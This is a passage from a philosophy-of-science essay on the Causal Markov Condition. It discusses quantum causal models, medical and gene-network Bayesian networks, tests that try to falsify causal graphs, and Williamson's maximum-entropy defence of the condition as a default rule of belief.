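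If a system C is the complete common cause of X and Y, the quantum counterpart of screening off is

ρ(XY | C) = ρ(X | C) ρ(Y | C).

This equation has the same form as the classical one, but its factors are matrices. The product of two matrices usually depends on their order, whereas here it must be the same in either order.

Allen and colleagues derive this rule much as they derive the classical one, but they replace determinism with the assumption that quantum systems, together with their surroundings, evolve reversibly. If C is the complete common cause of X and Y, any other system that influences X must be separate from any that influences Y. They prove that the influences can be separated in this way exactly when the equation holds.

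For a Bell test, the classical and quantum models give these two formulas:

Classical: P(A, B | a, b) = Σ P(λ) P(A | a, λ) P(B | b, λ), summing over λ

Quantum: P(A, B | a, b) = Tr[ρ (M(A | a) ⊗ N(B | b))]

In the quantum formula, ρ is a matrix for the state of the pair, M and N are matrices for the measurements at the two stations, ⊗ combines M and N into one matrix, and Tr means "add up the diagonal entries". Both formulas have one factor for the source and one for each station, and both have the same graph, with no arrow from either setting to the distant result. The structure of the model therefore rules out sending a signal between the stations, without any balancing of influences.

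If all the matrices are zero off the diagonal, the quantum formula reduces to the classical one, with the diagonal of ρ giving the probabilities of λ, and S cannot exceed 2. The off-diagonal entries of an entangled state allow S to reach 2.83, but no more. A dashed double-headed arrow between the results, like the one Gebharter and Retzlaff use for the factory, also rules out signals but would allow S to reach 4. The quantum model therefore explains the size of the correlations better than the arrow does.

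Some common origins fail the quantum rule. Allen and colleagues consider two ways to copy a quantum bit, a system with two basic states. In the first, someone measures it and prepares two new systems in the state found. The original is then the complete common cause of the copies, and the rule holds. In the second, a reversible operation spreads the original's state across the original and a blank second system, without any measurement. The rule then fails, because the blank system also influences both outputs. The graph must include the blank system as a second common cause, even though it always starts in the same state. A classical model could leave it out, because a variable that never varies cannot produce a correlation.

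Barrett, Lorenz and Oreshkov (2019), in *Quantum Causal Models*, extend the approach to networks of any size. They show that every reversible quantum circuit has a causal structure without loops and satisfies a quantum Markov condition after averaging over separate sources of noise. They also prove quantum versions of the d-separation theorem and of Pearl's rules for calculating the effects of interventions. As in the classical theorem, they must assume that the noise sources are independent, which they call "a substantial but common assumption" and do not try to justify.

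These models keep the form of the Causal Markov Condition and much of its use. One can still reason along the arrows. For instance, if a vertical measurement on the left gives "up", one can update the state of the pair, work forwards to the right-hand particle, and predict "up" with probability 0.85 along a direction 45 degrees away. Before the left result was known, that probability was 0.5, even for someone who knew the quantum state of the pair exactly. The left result is therefore still evidence about the right one when the common cause is known, so the models give up the original condition's requirement that the two results be independent given their common cause.

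Quantum causal models may also have limits. In extended versions of a thought experiment called Wigner's friend, one observer makes a measurement inside a sealed laboratory, and another treats the whole laboratory, including the first observer, as a quantum system. *Relating Wigner's Friend Scenarios to Nonclassical Causal Compatibility* (2023) proves that if certain inequalities fail in such a scenario, even a nonclassical causal model needs fine-tuning, whether or not it allows causal loops. Nobody can carry out this experiment with a human observer, so it is a weaker challenge than the Bell tests.

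### From entangled electrons to everyday variables

Pearl and Cartwright disagree about ordinary large-scale variables, and the Bell tests offer some support to each. Cartwright can cite actual correlations that a shared past cause apparently fails to screen off, so she no longer has to rely only on examples like her factory. These correlations also appear at large scale, in records on computers in separate buildings. A graph with only the settings, the records and a past common cause would give the wrong probabilities. Pearl's remark that such correlations in the macroscopic world would be a scientific miracle is too strong if it covers the readings of laboratory instruments.

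However, such correlations are very hard to produce. The Delft team cooled its diamonds to about 4 degrees above absolute zero, and only about six in every billion attempts to entangle the electrons succeeded. Outside a laboratory, particles constantly interact with their surroundings, which in effect removes the off-diagonal entries that make the two formulas differ. Allen and colleagues show that the quantum rule then becomes ordinary screening off.

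This supports Pearl's expectation for the variables that most researchers study, such as blood pressure, wages and rainfall. These variables can still violate the condition in a particular graph if it omits causes or describes them too coarsely. An epidemiologist who finds two symptoms still correlated among patients with the same disease has good reason to look for an unmeasured difference between the patients, and almost no reason to suspect entanglement.

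## Networks tested against medical and biological data

Engineers who build medical networks have to decide what to do when measurements remain correlated given their common cause. *Objective Probabilities in Expert Systems* (Sucar, Gillies and Gillies, 1993) describes an early case, a program that helps doctors steer an endoscope through the colon. The program looks for the lumen, the colon's open channel, in each video image and advises the doctor how to proceed. According to Gillies and Sudbury, a first version that used logical rules without probabilities was right in 39% of cases, and a version that used a Bayesian network was right in over 90%.

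This improvement is good evidence for using probabilities, but not for the Causal Markov Condition, since a network can interpret images well even if its arrows are not causal. A fault that the designers found in part of their network is more relevant evidence. In that part, the lumen causes a large dark region to appear on the screen, and arrows run from the region to measurements of its size, mean brightness and brightness variance. The condition requires the three measurements to be independent given the dark region.

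The designers had many videotapes in which an expert could point out the lumen, so they could test this requirement. Size was roughly independent of each of the other measurements, but mean and variance were strongly correlated. Williamson attributes this correlation to the mathematical connection between them.

A network that omits such a correlation counts the same evidence twice. Suppose that half of all images contain a large dark region, and that the mean and the variance each match such a region in 80% of the images that have one and 20% of those that don't. If both measurements match and they are independent given whether the region is present, the probability of a dark region is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. If the variance only repeats the information in the mean, the probability is 0.8. The designers removed the variance from the network, which then recognised the lumen better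 on every measure and ran faster.

Removing a variable that is not redundant loses information. In *Interpretation of hidden node methodology with network accuracy*, Bang, Pappas and Gillies instead added two hidden nodes to a network for recognising nerve cells in images, and its accuracy rose from about 59% to 83.9%. The hidden nodes model correlations that the original network did not account for, so the better predictions are not evidence that the nodes stand for anything real.

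### Several causes of one disease

Gillies and Sudbury think some violations are harder to repair. They focus on what they call multi-causal forks, in which several causes each raise the probability of one disease. Their main example is heart disease, whose causes include smoking, fast food, high blood pressure, diabetes and obesity. The simplest version has only two arrows:

smoking → heart disease ← fast food.

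Smoking and fast food have no parents in this graph, so the condition requires them to be independent, but they are correlated. Gillies and Sudbury conclude that the graph violates the condition in a different way from Salmon's interactive forks, because the correlated variables are causes of the third variable, not its effects.

Their model keeps the graph and drops the independence. It assumes that each cause raises the risk of disease whether or not the other is present, as in these invented figures:

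| Risk of heart disease | No fast food | Fast food |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 5% | 10% |
| Smokers | 10% | 20% |

To justify a cardiologist's advice to give up both habits, or at least one, Gillies and Sudbury try to prove that smokers as a group have a higher risk than non-smokers. An example by Germund Hesslow shows that this does not follow from the assumption alone. The contraceptive pill and pregnancy can each cause thrombosis, but pregnancy is more likely to. If women have no other contraceptive, those who do not take the pill are much more likely to become pregnant, so they may have more thrombosis than those who take it.

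By their first theorem, smokers have the higher risk if they are also more likely than non-smokers to eat fast food. Suppose 60% of smokers and 30% of non-smokers eat fast food. The smokers' risk is then 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 10% = 16%, and the non-smokers' is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 5% = 6.5%. Smokers have a higher risk in each column of the table, and a larger share of them is in the riskier column.

The second theorem covers amounts. If the probability of eating more than any given quantity of fast food never falls as smoking increases, then heavier smokers are at least as likely to have heart disease as lighter ones. The amount smoked matters in practice. In a study of British doctors that Gillies and Sudbury quote, yearly lung cancer deaths per 100,000 men were 10 among non-smokers, 52 among light smokers and 224 among the heaviest smokers.

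A referee objected that people with yellow teeth also have more lung cancer, but whitening their teeth would not help. Gillies and Sudbury reply that their model assumes that smoking causes the disease, whereas yellow teeth do not. The reply is correct, but it suggests that the model's causal arrows justify the advice and the theorems add little. If smoking does not affect diet, smokers who quit move up one row in the table and stay in the same column. Their average risk falls from 16% to 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 5% = 8%, which is above the non-smokers' 6.5% because people who quit still eat more fast food.

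In Hesslow's example, stopping the pill is bad advice because the pill prevents pregnancy, which can itself cause thrombosis. The same statistics could arise if doctors prescribed the pill mainly to women who were unlikely to conceive anyway, and then stopping it would lower the risk of thrombosis. Giving the right advice therefore requires knowing whether there is an arrow from the pill to pregnancy. Gillies and Sudbury agree that adding this arrow gives a satisfactory graph that obeys the Causal Markov Condition, but they know of no evidence for an arrow between smoking and fast food.

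A defender of the condition can reply that the heart disease graph is not causally sufficient. Smoking and eating fast food presumably have a common cause that the graph omits, such as poverty, upbringing or a disposition that Gillies and Sudbury call "improvidence". Pearl's remedy would be to add this cause to the graph as a latent variable.

Gillies and Sudbury object that this replaces a well-tested model with a speculative one. Researchers would have to find a way to measure improvidence, show that it causes both habits, and check that it screens them off from each other. Gillies and Sudbury compare careless use of latent variables to fixing a failed equation by adding an unobservable quantity, defined as whatever makes the equation hold.

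This is a fair criticism of anyone who claims to know what the latent variable is, but a defender of the Causal Markov Condition does not need to know. A graph with a double-headed arrow between smoking and fast food leaves the common cause unidentified, and it also predicts that quitting will reduce the smokers' risk to 8%. The defender can add that asking what the common cause is can be useful. If improvident people also avoid exercise, then lack of exercise causes part of the extra risk in the table, and quitting will help less than the figures suggest. Someone who accepts the correlation without explanation may never look for this. Gillies and Sudbury have therefore shown that people can reason about treatments without assuming that the causes are independent, but they have not shown that the condition fails for a causally sufficient set of variables.

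### Testing the independences that a graph implies

Gillies and Sudbury say that any causal network is a conjecture that researchers should test against data. Researchers usually list the independences that the screening-off form requires and test each one. The sprinkler graph has only five such independences, but a large network can have thousands.

It is hard to say how many failed tests are enough to reject a graph. At the usual 5% significance level, even a correct graph should fail about one test in twenty by chance. The real rate of false alarms may be higher, because no general-purpose test of conditional independence has its stated error rate on every kind of data.

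Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test*, propose comparing a causal graph with copies that keep the same pattern of arrows but randomly shuffle the variable names. They count how many of the shuffled graphs fit the data at least as well as the original. The comparison is fair because each shuffled graph implies the same number of independences as the original, with the same numbers of variables to condition on.

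The method only works for a graph with a distinctive pattern of independencies. If the graph is a fork with three variables, a third of all relabellings put the same variable in the middle and so imply the same independence, which means the graph could never do significantly better than chance.

Eulig and colleagues tried the method on three sets of data for which specialists had proposed a causal graph:

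| Data | Variables | Implied independences that failed | Shuffled graphs that did as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signalling molecules in 853 human immune cells | 11 | 8% | 3.1% |
| Fuel use and other features of 398 car models | 6 | 50% | under 1% |
| Delays in a cloud computing service | 39 | 22% | under 1% |

All three graphs failed more than 5% of their tests, so a researcher who tolerated only 5% would have rejected them all. But all three did significantly better than the shuffled graphs. This is hard to do. When the team simulated experts who knew the arrows among 80% of the variables and guessed the rest, their graphs were on average not significantly better than random.

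The test by Eulig and colleagues provides more evidence about whether a graph is correct than about whether the Causal Markov Condition holds. They assume that some true graph satisfies the condition, so they attribute failures to mistaken arrows, hidden common causes or unreliable statistical tests. Someone who doubted the condition could attribute the same failures to common causes that don't screen off their effects from one another.

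*Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events* (Orchard, Faller and Janzing, 2026) tests a graph with a single unusual event. Suppose a fault starts in one part of a computer system, A, and the proposed graph is A → B. On the day of the fault, A is as slow as it gets on one day in ten, while B is as slow as it gets on one day in a million. Even if B were that slow only on days in A's slowest 10%, it would be that slow on only one in 100,000 of those days. The graph is therefore probably wrong, and something other than A probably slowed B down.

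The calculation is approximate because it treats all of A's slowest days alike. It also goes wrong if someone picks the event for testing because it looks strange. But the method is useful where faults are rare or expensive to repeat. Like the shuffling test, it assumes the true graph satisfies the condition.

### Checking gene networks by intervention

Researchers can use interventions to check a graph without relying on screening off. Biologists can disable or suppress a gene with the gene-editing technique CRISPR and measure the activity of thousands of others in single cells. If one gene affects another according to a graph, suppressing the first should normally change the activity of the second.

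In *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference*, Sprengel and Velten (2026) compared six ways of finding gene networks from interventional data. Four fit causal models, and the other two are simpler. "Mean Difference" measures how much the average activity of one gene changes when another is suppressed, and GRNBoost2 predicts each gene's activity from that of the others without accounting for the interventions.

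Sprengel and Velten first simulated gene networks whose arrows they knew. They scored each method on the share of its arrows that were right and, with less weight, the share of the true arrows it found. A perfect score is 1. With 10 genes and no measurement noise, the causal methods AVICI and DCDI scored 0.92 and 0.90, ahead of Mean Difference at 0.80 and GRNBoost2 at 0.53. But with 40 genes and realistic noise, Mean Difference did best.

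The researchers then tested the methods on data from an experiment on real melanoma cells, which had targeted 248 genes, of which 221 passed quality checks. Nobody knows the true network, so they checked whether the genes that changed when one gene was disabled were that gene's descendants in each predicted graph. Mean Difference again did best, and on random sets of 40 genes many of the methods scored close to chance. Among the methods that could handle all 221 genes, no two predicted networks overlapped by more than 4.8%, so at most one can be close to the true network.

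These results are weak evidence of which method is best at finding *direct* causes. Mean Difference has an advantage because both it and the check use changes after an intervention. If one gene affects a second and the second affects a third, Mean Difference is likely to add an arrow straight from the first to the third.

*Causal Network Discovery from Interventional Count Data with Latent Linear DAGs* (2026) compares a network for 200 genes in leukaemia cells with 504 known links between regulatory proteins and genes. These links are an imperfect check on the network because they record where a protein attaches to DNA, and a protein can attach without changing the gene's activity.

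In real cells, many things can go wrong at once, so a poor score does not identify the cause. Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Gene Regulatory Network Inference Break?*, therefore simulated 25 genes, usually in 800 cells, and introduced one problem at a time. They tested six methods, including simple correlation, the PC algorithm and NOTEARS, which looks for a loop-free set of linear equations with few arrows. On clean data, these three scored 0.81, 0.92 and 0.99 out of 1 for finding which genes have an arrow between them, ignoring its direction. The table gives the change in each score when a problem was at its worst:

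| Problem | Correlation | PC | NOTEARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of readings replaced by zero | −0.28 | −0.41 | −0.46 |
| 16 hidden common causes | −0.21 | −0.28 | −0.34 |
| Half the cells follow a different network | −0.31 | −0.42 | −0.42 |
| Feedback added to about half the arrows | −0.18 | −0.12 | −0.07 |
| Strength of influences drifts over time | −0.14 | −0.20 | −0.05 |

Lost readings, hidden causes and mixed cells removed most of the causal methods' advantage over correlation. With most readings lost, correlation, PC and NOTEARS all scored between 0.51 and 0.53. Increasing the number of cells from 200 to 3,200 raised no method's score by more than 0.07. NOTEARS performed well despite feedback and drift, but the simulation used the kind of linear equations that it assumes. NOTEARS was also much better than correlation at finding the direction of arrows.

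This may explain why earlier benchmarks on real cells, such as CausalBench, found that causal methods did not reliably beat simpler ones. The methods' failure does not count against the Causal Markov Condition, because apart from the feedback loops, the simulated systems all satisfy the condition once the graph includes the hidden causes, the true activity of each gene, and the type and stage of each cell. The methods fail because they lack this information.

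### What a failed test can mean

Suppose that a gene R regulates genes A and B, and that A and B are still correlated among cells with the same activity of R. The graph A ← R → B has failed a test. A larger sample and an experiment on each gene can rule out some explanations but not others:

| Explanation | Correlation in a much larger sample | Effect of suppressing A or B on the other |
|---|---|---|
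| Chance | disappears | none |
| A missing arrow between A and B | remains | suppressing one changes the other |
| A hidden common cause of A and B | remains | none |
| Noisy readings of R | remains | none |
| R does not screen off A from B | remains | none |

Only the last explanation is a real violation of the condition, and researchers cannot distinguish it from the two above it using the table alone. They would have to measure R more accurately and look for other common causes. If they find one that removes the correlation, the condition holds. Otherwise, they may have found a violation or may have missed a common cause.

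The missing-arrow row also applies only if the effect is detectable. A weak influence may not show up in a few hundred cells, and another gene may compensate for the suppressed one.

Researchers need to know a good deal about a system before they can interpret a failed test. Andersen's *Why adoption of causal modeling methods requires some metaphysics* describes a physiology department at Simon Fraser University in Canada where a colleague offered to teach causal network methods and others declined. They worried that the software would return a graph even if their data didn't meet its assumptions, and that they would have no other way to check the result.

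Andersen thinks they were right to be cautious. Some kidney researchers study tiny blood vessels while others study the whole renal system, so variables from the two groups may describe overlapping parts of the same system. The body also keeps blood pressure steady through several mechanisms that balance one another, so a real cause may show no correlation with its effect. A physiologist who knows how each measurement was made may recognise an overlap or a balancing mechanism that the software cannot detect from the numbers.

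## The condition as a default rule

Scientists often have to reason about a system before they know whether the Causal Markov Condition holds for it. The philosopher Jon Williamson argues that they should assume the condition until they have evidence against it. In *A Dynamic Interaction Between Machine Learning and the Philosophy of Science* (2004), he accepts that the condition has counterexamples and thinks that failures are quite widespread. A Bayesian network is therefore unlikely to match a system's real probabilities exactly. But he holds that such a network is the best model for someone who knows only the causal graph and each variable's probabilities given its parents.

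Gabbay and Williamson call the Causal Markov Condition "a good default assumption" in *Recursive Causality in Bayesian Networks and Self-Fibring Networks* (2004), citing a 2001 paper by Williamson. In his 2005 book *Bayesian Nets and Causality*, Williamson builds a general account of causal reasoning on this assumption.

Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines apply the condition to the system itself, for example to how often two symptoms occur together, while Williamson applies it to how strongly a person ought to expect them together. If the symptoms turn out to be correlated among patients with the same disease, the claim about the system is false for that graph. This doesn't refute the claim about belief, because the person now has new evidence and ought to believe something different.

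### Degrees of belief and entropy

The argument relies on objective Bayesianism, which Williamson (2005) explains and defends in *Philosophies of Probability*. Bayesians interpret a probability as a degree of belief, which they measure by the bets a person would accept. Someone who believes to degree 0.7 that a patient will recover would pay 70 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the patient recovers. Degrees of belief have to obey the laws of probability, because otherwise an opponent could choose a set of bets that would lose the person money whatever happened.

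Strict subjective Bayesians require nothing more. On their view, someone may be certain that a coin will land tails even after seeing it land heads in half of its previous tosses. Objective Bayesians add two norms:

- **Empirical:** degrees of belief should fit whatever the person knows.
- **Logical:** they should otherwise be as non-committal as possible.

Suppose a coin looks symmetrical, has landed heads in 47 of 100 tosses, and comes from a mint that reports a frequency of heads of 0.45 for its coins. The empirical norm restricts the probability of heads to the range from 0.45 to 0.5. Under the logical norm, the probability is then 0.5, the least committal value in that range.

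Where the norms conflict, the empirical one takes precedence. Williamson illustrates this with a case from Jakob Bernoulli's posthumous 1713 book. Three ships leave port, and news arrives that one has sunk. Someone who knew nothing else should give each ship a one-third probability of having sunk. But someone who remembers that one ship was rotten, badly equipped and under a new captain should think that ship the most likely to have sunk.

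To make "non-committal" precise, objective Bayesians use entropy, which measures how evenly a set of probabilities is spread:

H(P) = −Σ P(v) log P(v),

where the sum runs over every combination v of values of the variables. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads 80% of the time has 0.72 bits, and a coin that always lands heads has none. The maximum entropy rule, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957, is to choose the probabilities with the highest entropy among all those that fit the evidence.

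This rule makes variables independent wherever the evidence does not link them. Williamson represents these links with a graph that has a line between any two variables that appear in the same piece of knowledge. If every route between X and Y passes through Z, the maximum entropy probabilities make X and Y independent given Z. In Reichenbach's theatre troupe, one table links the food to the leading lady's illness and another links it to the leading man's. Every route between the illnesses passes through the food, so someone who knows only these tables and how often the food is tainted should believe that the illnesses are independent given the food.

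### A party with three guests

Maximum entropy alone gives the wrong answer for common effects. The best-known example is a puzzle that Daniel Hunter published in the 1980s. Janzing (2021) reports in *Causal versions of Maximum Entropy and Principle of Insufficient Reason* that Hunter credited Norman Dalkey with discovering the puzzle and Pearl with first using it against maximum entropy.

In a simplified version, Al and Bill each have a probability of 1/2 of going to a party, and neither knows anything about the other guests' plans. Clyde phones the host to ask who is coming. He goes if exactly one of Al and Bill is going, stays at home if neither is, and tosses a fair coin if both are. Clyde's way of deciding gives no reason to think Al's and Bill's plans are connected, so the probability that both go should be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

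Let x be the probability that both go. Since each goes with probability 1/2, the probability that neither goes is also x, and the probability that only Al goes is ½ − x, as it is for Bill. Clyde's coin adds one bit of uncertainty whenever both go. The total entropy is therefore

H = −2x log x − 2(½ − x) log(½ − x) + x.

The entropy is highest when (½ − x)/x = 1/√2, which makes x about 0.293. It is then 2.27 bits, compared with 2.25 if Al and Bill are independent. Plain maximization therefore makes them dependent, so hearing that Al is going should raise the probability that Bill is going from 0.5 to 0.59.

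Hunter's own figures have the opposite effect. In his version, Clyde goes with probability 0.1 if Al and Bill both go, 0.5 if only one of them goes, and 0.8 if neither goes. Nothing is known about how likely Al and Bill are to go. Maximum entropy then gives Bill a 0.48 probability of going, which falls to 0.41 if Al is going.

Janzing gives a simpler example of the problem. A ball enters a device through one of three openings. The first opening leads to a fork with two possible exits, while the other two both lead to a third exit. Without further information, each opening should have a probability of 1/3. But treating the four possible routes through the device as equally likely gives the first opening a probability of 1/2, just because more could happen to the ball after it enters there. In the same way, plain maximization makes it more likely that Al and Bill both go, because that leaves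 Clyde's decision open.

### Adding causal knowledge

Williamson argues that the calculation goes wrong because it uses the numbers about Clyde but leaves out the knowledge that Al's and Bill's decisions are causes of his. Learning that two events have a common cause may make either one evidence for the other, but learning that they have a common effect gives no such reason to connect them.

He turns this into the Causal Irrelevance Principle. Suppose a person adds a variable to those she is considering and knows that it causes none of the others. Her beliefs about the others should then stay the same, as long as they are compatible with what she knows about the new variable. Clyde's decision causes neither Al's nor Bill's, so anyone who learns how he decides should keep the probability that Al and Bill both go at 0.25.

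The principle has to be limited to knowledge of how the new variable's value is determined, because knowing the value itself can be evidence about the other variables. For example, Clyde's presence at the party is evidence about who else is there. Janzing draws a similar distinction. Suppose a reliable informant rules out only theVcombination in which all three guests attend, without explaining why. It is then reasonable to treat the other seven possible combinations as equally likely. The probability that Bill attends is then 3/7, but it is 1/3 if Al attends, so the two are dependent. But if all three can't attend because Clyde avoids seeing the others together, Al's and Bill's attendance should remain independent.

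With this principle, maximum entropy yields the Causal Markov Condition. The derivation below assumes that someone knows the causal graph and each variable's probabilities given its parents.

1. List the variables with causes before effects. The last variable causes none of the others, so it should not change her beliefs about them. The same is true of the last remaining variable each time she removes one. She can therefore form her beliefs by adding one variable at a time in causal order, without revising what she already believes.
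2. When she adds a variable X, the total entropy is H(earlier variables) + H(X | earlier variables). The second term is the average uncertainty about X that would remain if she knew all the earlier variables. Her beliefs about the earlier variables are already fixed, so she can maximize only this term.
3. Extra information never increases average uncertainty, so H(X | earlier variables) is at most H(X | parents). She already knows the probabilities of X given its parents and has settled her beliefs about the parents, so H(X | parents) is fixed.
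4. The two quantities are equal exactly when the other earlier variables give no further information about X once the parents are known. Entropy is therefore highest when X is independent of those variables given its parents.
5. Multiplying together the probabilities of each variable given its parents gives the factorization form of the condition.

Williamson's argument avoids the circularity in the Pearl–Verma theorem, which has to assume that causally unconnected error terms are uncorrelated. Williamson needs only the weaker claim that a person who knows of no causal connection should not believe in a correlation. His conclusion is therefore also only about belief.

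Janzing gives a different argument for a similar rule. In 2006, Sun and colleagues proposed maximizing the entropy of the cause first, and then the entropy of the effect given the cause. Janzing derives their rule from the idea that one mechanism selects the cause and a separate one produces the effect from it. His derivation independently supports treating causes and effects differently, though he reports problems in extending the rule from a single cause and effect to arbitrary causal graphs.

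### What overrides the default

The default gives way when a person learns something that conflicts with it, because the empirical norm takes priority. Suppose that a town council knows that Cartwright's factory yields the chemical on 80% of working days and the pollutant on 80%, but knows nothing about how the two are related. It should expect both on 64% of working days. What it learns next determines how far it should depart from this figure:

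| What else the council knows | Both | Chemical only | Pollutant only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64% | 16% | 16% | 4% |
| Both appear on at least 75% of working days | 75% | 5% | 5% | 15% |
| Neither ever appears without the other | 80% | 0% | 0% | 20% |

In the middle row, the council departs from independence only as far as the evidence requires. In the last row, the evidence fully determines the council's probabilities. The same method works for any non-causal dependence that a person can state in numbers, such as the fixed sum of a pendulum's kinetic and potential energy. Williamson treats logical connections much like causal ones. For example, the graph can have arrows from "C" and "D" to "C and D", which explain why "C and D" depends on "D or E".

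A mere suspicion of dependence is harder to use. If chemists tell the council only that the two products are "somehow related", the maximum entropy rule cannot take this into account until somebody turns it into a constraint. Williamson thinks he has solved this problem for causal knowledge, but acknowledges that it remains open for many other kinds of qualitative knowledge.

A related objection is that the default makes it impossible to learn from experience. If nothing in a person's evidence connects one raven's colour with another's, maximum entropy makes the colours independent. Even after seeing a million black ravens, the person would still give the next one a probability of 1/2 of being black. Williamson replies that the person's knowledge that the birds are all ravens does connect their colours. But he admits that existing methods for including such knowledge handle only rather simple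 cases.

The council needs an answer to this objection because it must be able to tell when its default is failing. If it treats each day's output as unrelated to every other day's, its forecast for the next day will stay the same even after 50 working days on which the products always appear together. Objective Bayesians can avoid this by treating the observed frequencies as new constraints and maximizing entropy again. This policy is workable, but it requires statistical methods, not the maximum entropy rule, to determine how much 50 days of data show about the factory.

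### Building a network in two stages

Williamson proposes a two-stage method. The modeller first builds a Bayesian network from causal knowledge and the available probabilities. When there are enough data, the modeller refines the network, for example by adding arrows, so that its probabilities are closer to those of the system.

Conditional mutual information shows which arrow to add. For variables X and Y and a set of variables Z, it is

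I(X; Y | Z) = Σ P(x, y, z) log [P(x, y | z) / (P(x | z) P(y | z))],

where the sum runs over all combinations of their values. It measures how much Y reveals about X, on average, to someone who already knows Z. It is zero exactly when Z screens off X from Y.

Let Z be the current parents of X. Adding an arrow from Y to X reduces the network's error by exactly I(X; Y | Z). The error is the cross-entropy distance Σ P(v) log [P(v)/Q(v)], where P is the true probability of each combination of values and Q is the network's. A modeller can therefore calculate this reduction for every arrow that would not create a loop, add the arrow with the largest reduction, and repeat.

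Take the network for steering an endoscope. In the earlier illustration, where the variance of the brightness repeats the information in the mean, their mutual information given the region is 0.72 bits. Suppose that the region's size and mean are also slightly dependent, so that both match in 66% of images with a dark region, instead of the 64% expected under independence, and both fail to match in 66% of the other images. The mutual information between size and mean given the region is then only 0.01 bits. The modeller should connect the mean to the variance first and might leave the size and mean unconnected.

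With the new arrow, the network no longer counts the same evidence twice, so the probability of a dark region when both measurements match falls from 0.94 to the correct 0.8. The designers avoided the double counting by removing the variance, but adding an arrow also works when the second measurement contains some information of its own.

A refined network can contain arrows that would give wrong predictions about interventions, such as an arrow from the mean brightness of a region to its variance, which nobody thinks is causal. The modeller therefore needs to record which arrows came from causal knowledge and which from the data. The modeller also needs a rule for when to stop adding arrows, because mutual information in a finite sample is almost always slightly above zero.

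Adding one arrow at a time can also miss a dependence. If a bell rings when two fair coins match, neither coin alone gives any information about the bell, so neither arrow seems useful when considered separately, even though the two coins together give one bit.

The University of Kent lists a 2003 paper by Williamson, Jung-Wook Bang and Raphael Chaleil that applies two-stage networks to predicting metabolic networks. An informative test of the default would compare a two-stage network with one that starts with no arrows and learns from the same data. Accurate predictions alone would not show that the default is good, because the second stage can correct a bad starting network. If causal knowledge is a good default, it should help most when data are scarce.

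### Does the rule depend on the choice of variables?

Critics of maximum entropy have long objected that its results depend on how a person describes a problem. In an example that Williamson takes from Halpern and Koller, someone knows nothing about a book and considers only whether it is colourful. Maximum entropy gives "not colourful" a probability of 1/2. Someone else considers whether the book is red, whether it is blue and whether it is green. Maximum entropy gives each of the eight combinations 1/8, including "not red, not blue and not green". If "colourful" means "red, blue or green", the two people assign probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to the same thing.

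Paris and Vencovská reply that a person who adds the three colours to her vocabulary should keep the word "colourful" and her knowledge of how it relates to them. Williamson reports that the probability of "not colourful" then remains 1/2, but this follows only if she also keeps her earlier probability of 1/2 as a constraint. The definition of "colourful" alone leaves eight possible combinations of the colours, so maximum entropy would give "not colourful" a probability of 1/8. Keeping the earlier probability removes the inconsistency for one person who refines her description, but not for two people who start with different descriptions.

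The problem affects the Causal Markov Condition directly. If the forecaster records air pressure only as "high" or "low", then by default she should ignore the barometer once she has recorded the pressure as "low". So when an accurate barometer reads "very low", she expects a storm with probability 0.6, while a colleague who follows the same rule but records "very low" as a separate value expects one with probability 0.8.

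Williamson accepts that this kind of dependence is unavoidable but argues that it is not a defect. A vocabulary contains knowledge about the world, such as which distinctions matter, so people with different vocabularies have different background knowledge. He also cites a theorem by Halpern and Koller. If a rule for choosing beliefs respects the evidence and ignores irrelevant information, it can be independent of vocabulary only if it permits *every* set of beliefs that fits the evidence. A critic who insists on such independence must therefore give up default rules of this kind.

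This is a good defence of the forecaster's rationality, but it does not show that she has chosen good variables, so the difficulty of defining "well chosen" remains. The difficulty matters less on Williamson's view, because the forecaster can treat a failure of screening off as a reason to revise her variables without having to decide whether it refutes a law.

### Caution, and success in prediction

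Williamson considers several reasons for being non-committal. One is efficiency, since calculating probabilities is quicker than asking experts for thousands of them. He thinks the most decisive reason is caution. If a patient's symptoms fit both meningitis and flu, and nothing indicates which is more likely, a doctor who gives meningitis a probability of zero takes a serious risk, while one with non-committal beliefs will keep meningitis in mind.

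Cartwright's factory shows one exact sense in which the default is cautious. Suppose that each working day a forecaster pays a penalty of −log P, where P is the probability she gave to what happened. She knows only that each product appears on 80% of working days. She can adopt the default, or she can follow a hunch that the products are linked and give a probability of 0.7 to both and 0.1 to each of the other three outcomes. Her average penalty in bits depends on how the factory works:

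| How the factory works | Default | Hunch |
|---|---|---|
| The products always appear together | 1.44 | 1.08 |
| They are independent | 1.44 | 1.53 |
| They appear apart as often as possible | 1.44 | 1.64 |

The hunch lowers the average penalty if it is right, but only the default guarantees an average penalty of no more than 1.44 bits. With any other set of beliefs, the average penalty exceeds 1.44 bits if the products are in fact independent.

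However, beliefs that are cautious overall can lead to bold conclusions about a particular question. For example, someone who applies the default without knowing that the endoscope network's two brightness measurements overlap will be too confident that an image contains a dark region. Similarly, several symptoms often share an unrecorded source, so the default can make a doctor overconfident in a diagnosis. Caution is therefore a less clear reason for adopting the default than the meningitis example suggests.

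Williamson also uses his view to argue that Bayesian networks work well because they are the best models available given limited knowledge, rather than because the condition is true. But the best available model can still predict badly. If strong, unknown dependences were everywhere, a person who followed the rule would be rational, but their predictions would usually be wrong.

A full explanation must also include facts about the world. The causal graph and the probability tables contain real information, and many tasks require only the right ranking of possibilities. For example, counting the brightness twice changes the probability of a dark region from 0.8 to 0.94, but the doctor gets the same advice either way. The rest of the explanation must be that the dependences a network omits are usually weak or rare. This is an empirical claim, close to what Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines believe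 about large-scale systems.

Glymour criticized Williamson's book in a 2009 review, and Williamson replied in the same issue of the journal. Their exchange reflected an existing disagreement about how often the condition fails. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines had written in 1993 that a persuasive case against the condition would have to identify large-scale systems that violate it and give a strong reason to think that other systems of interest do too. They thought nobody had made such a case. If they are right, there is little need to retreat, as Williamson does, from a claim about the world to one about belief. His retreat is worthwhile if failures are common enough to matter but not so common that the default is usually misleading.

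### Causation as a way of organizing beliefs

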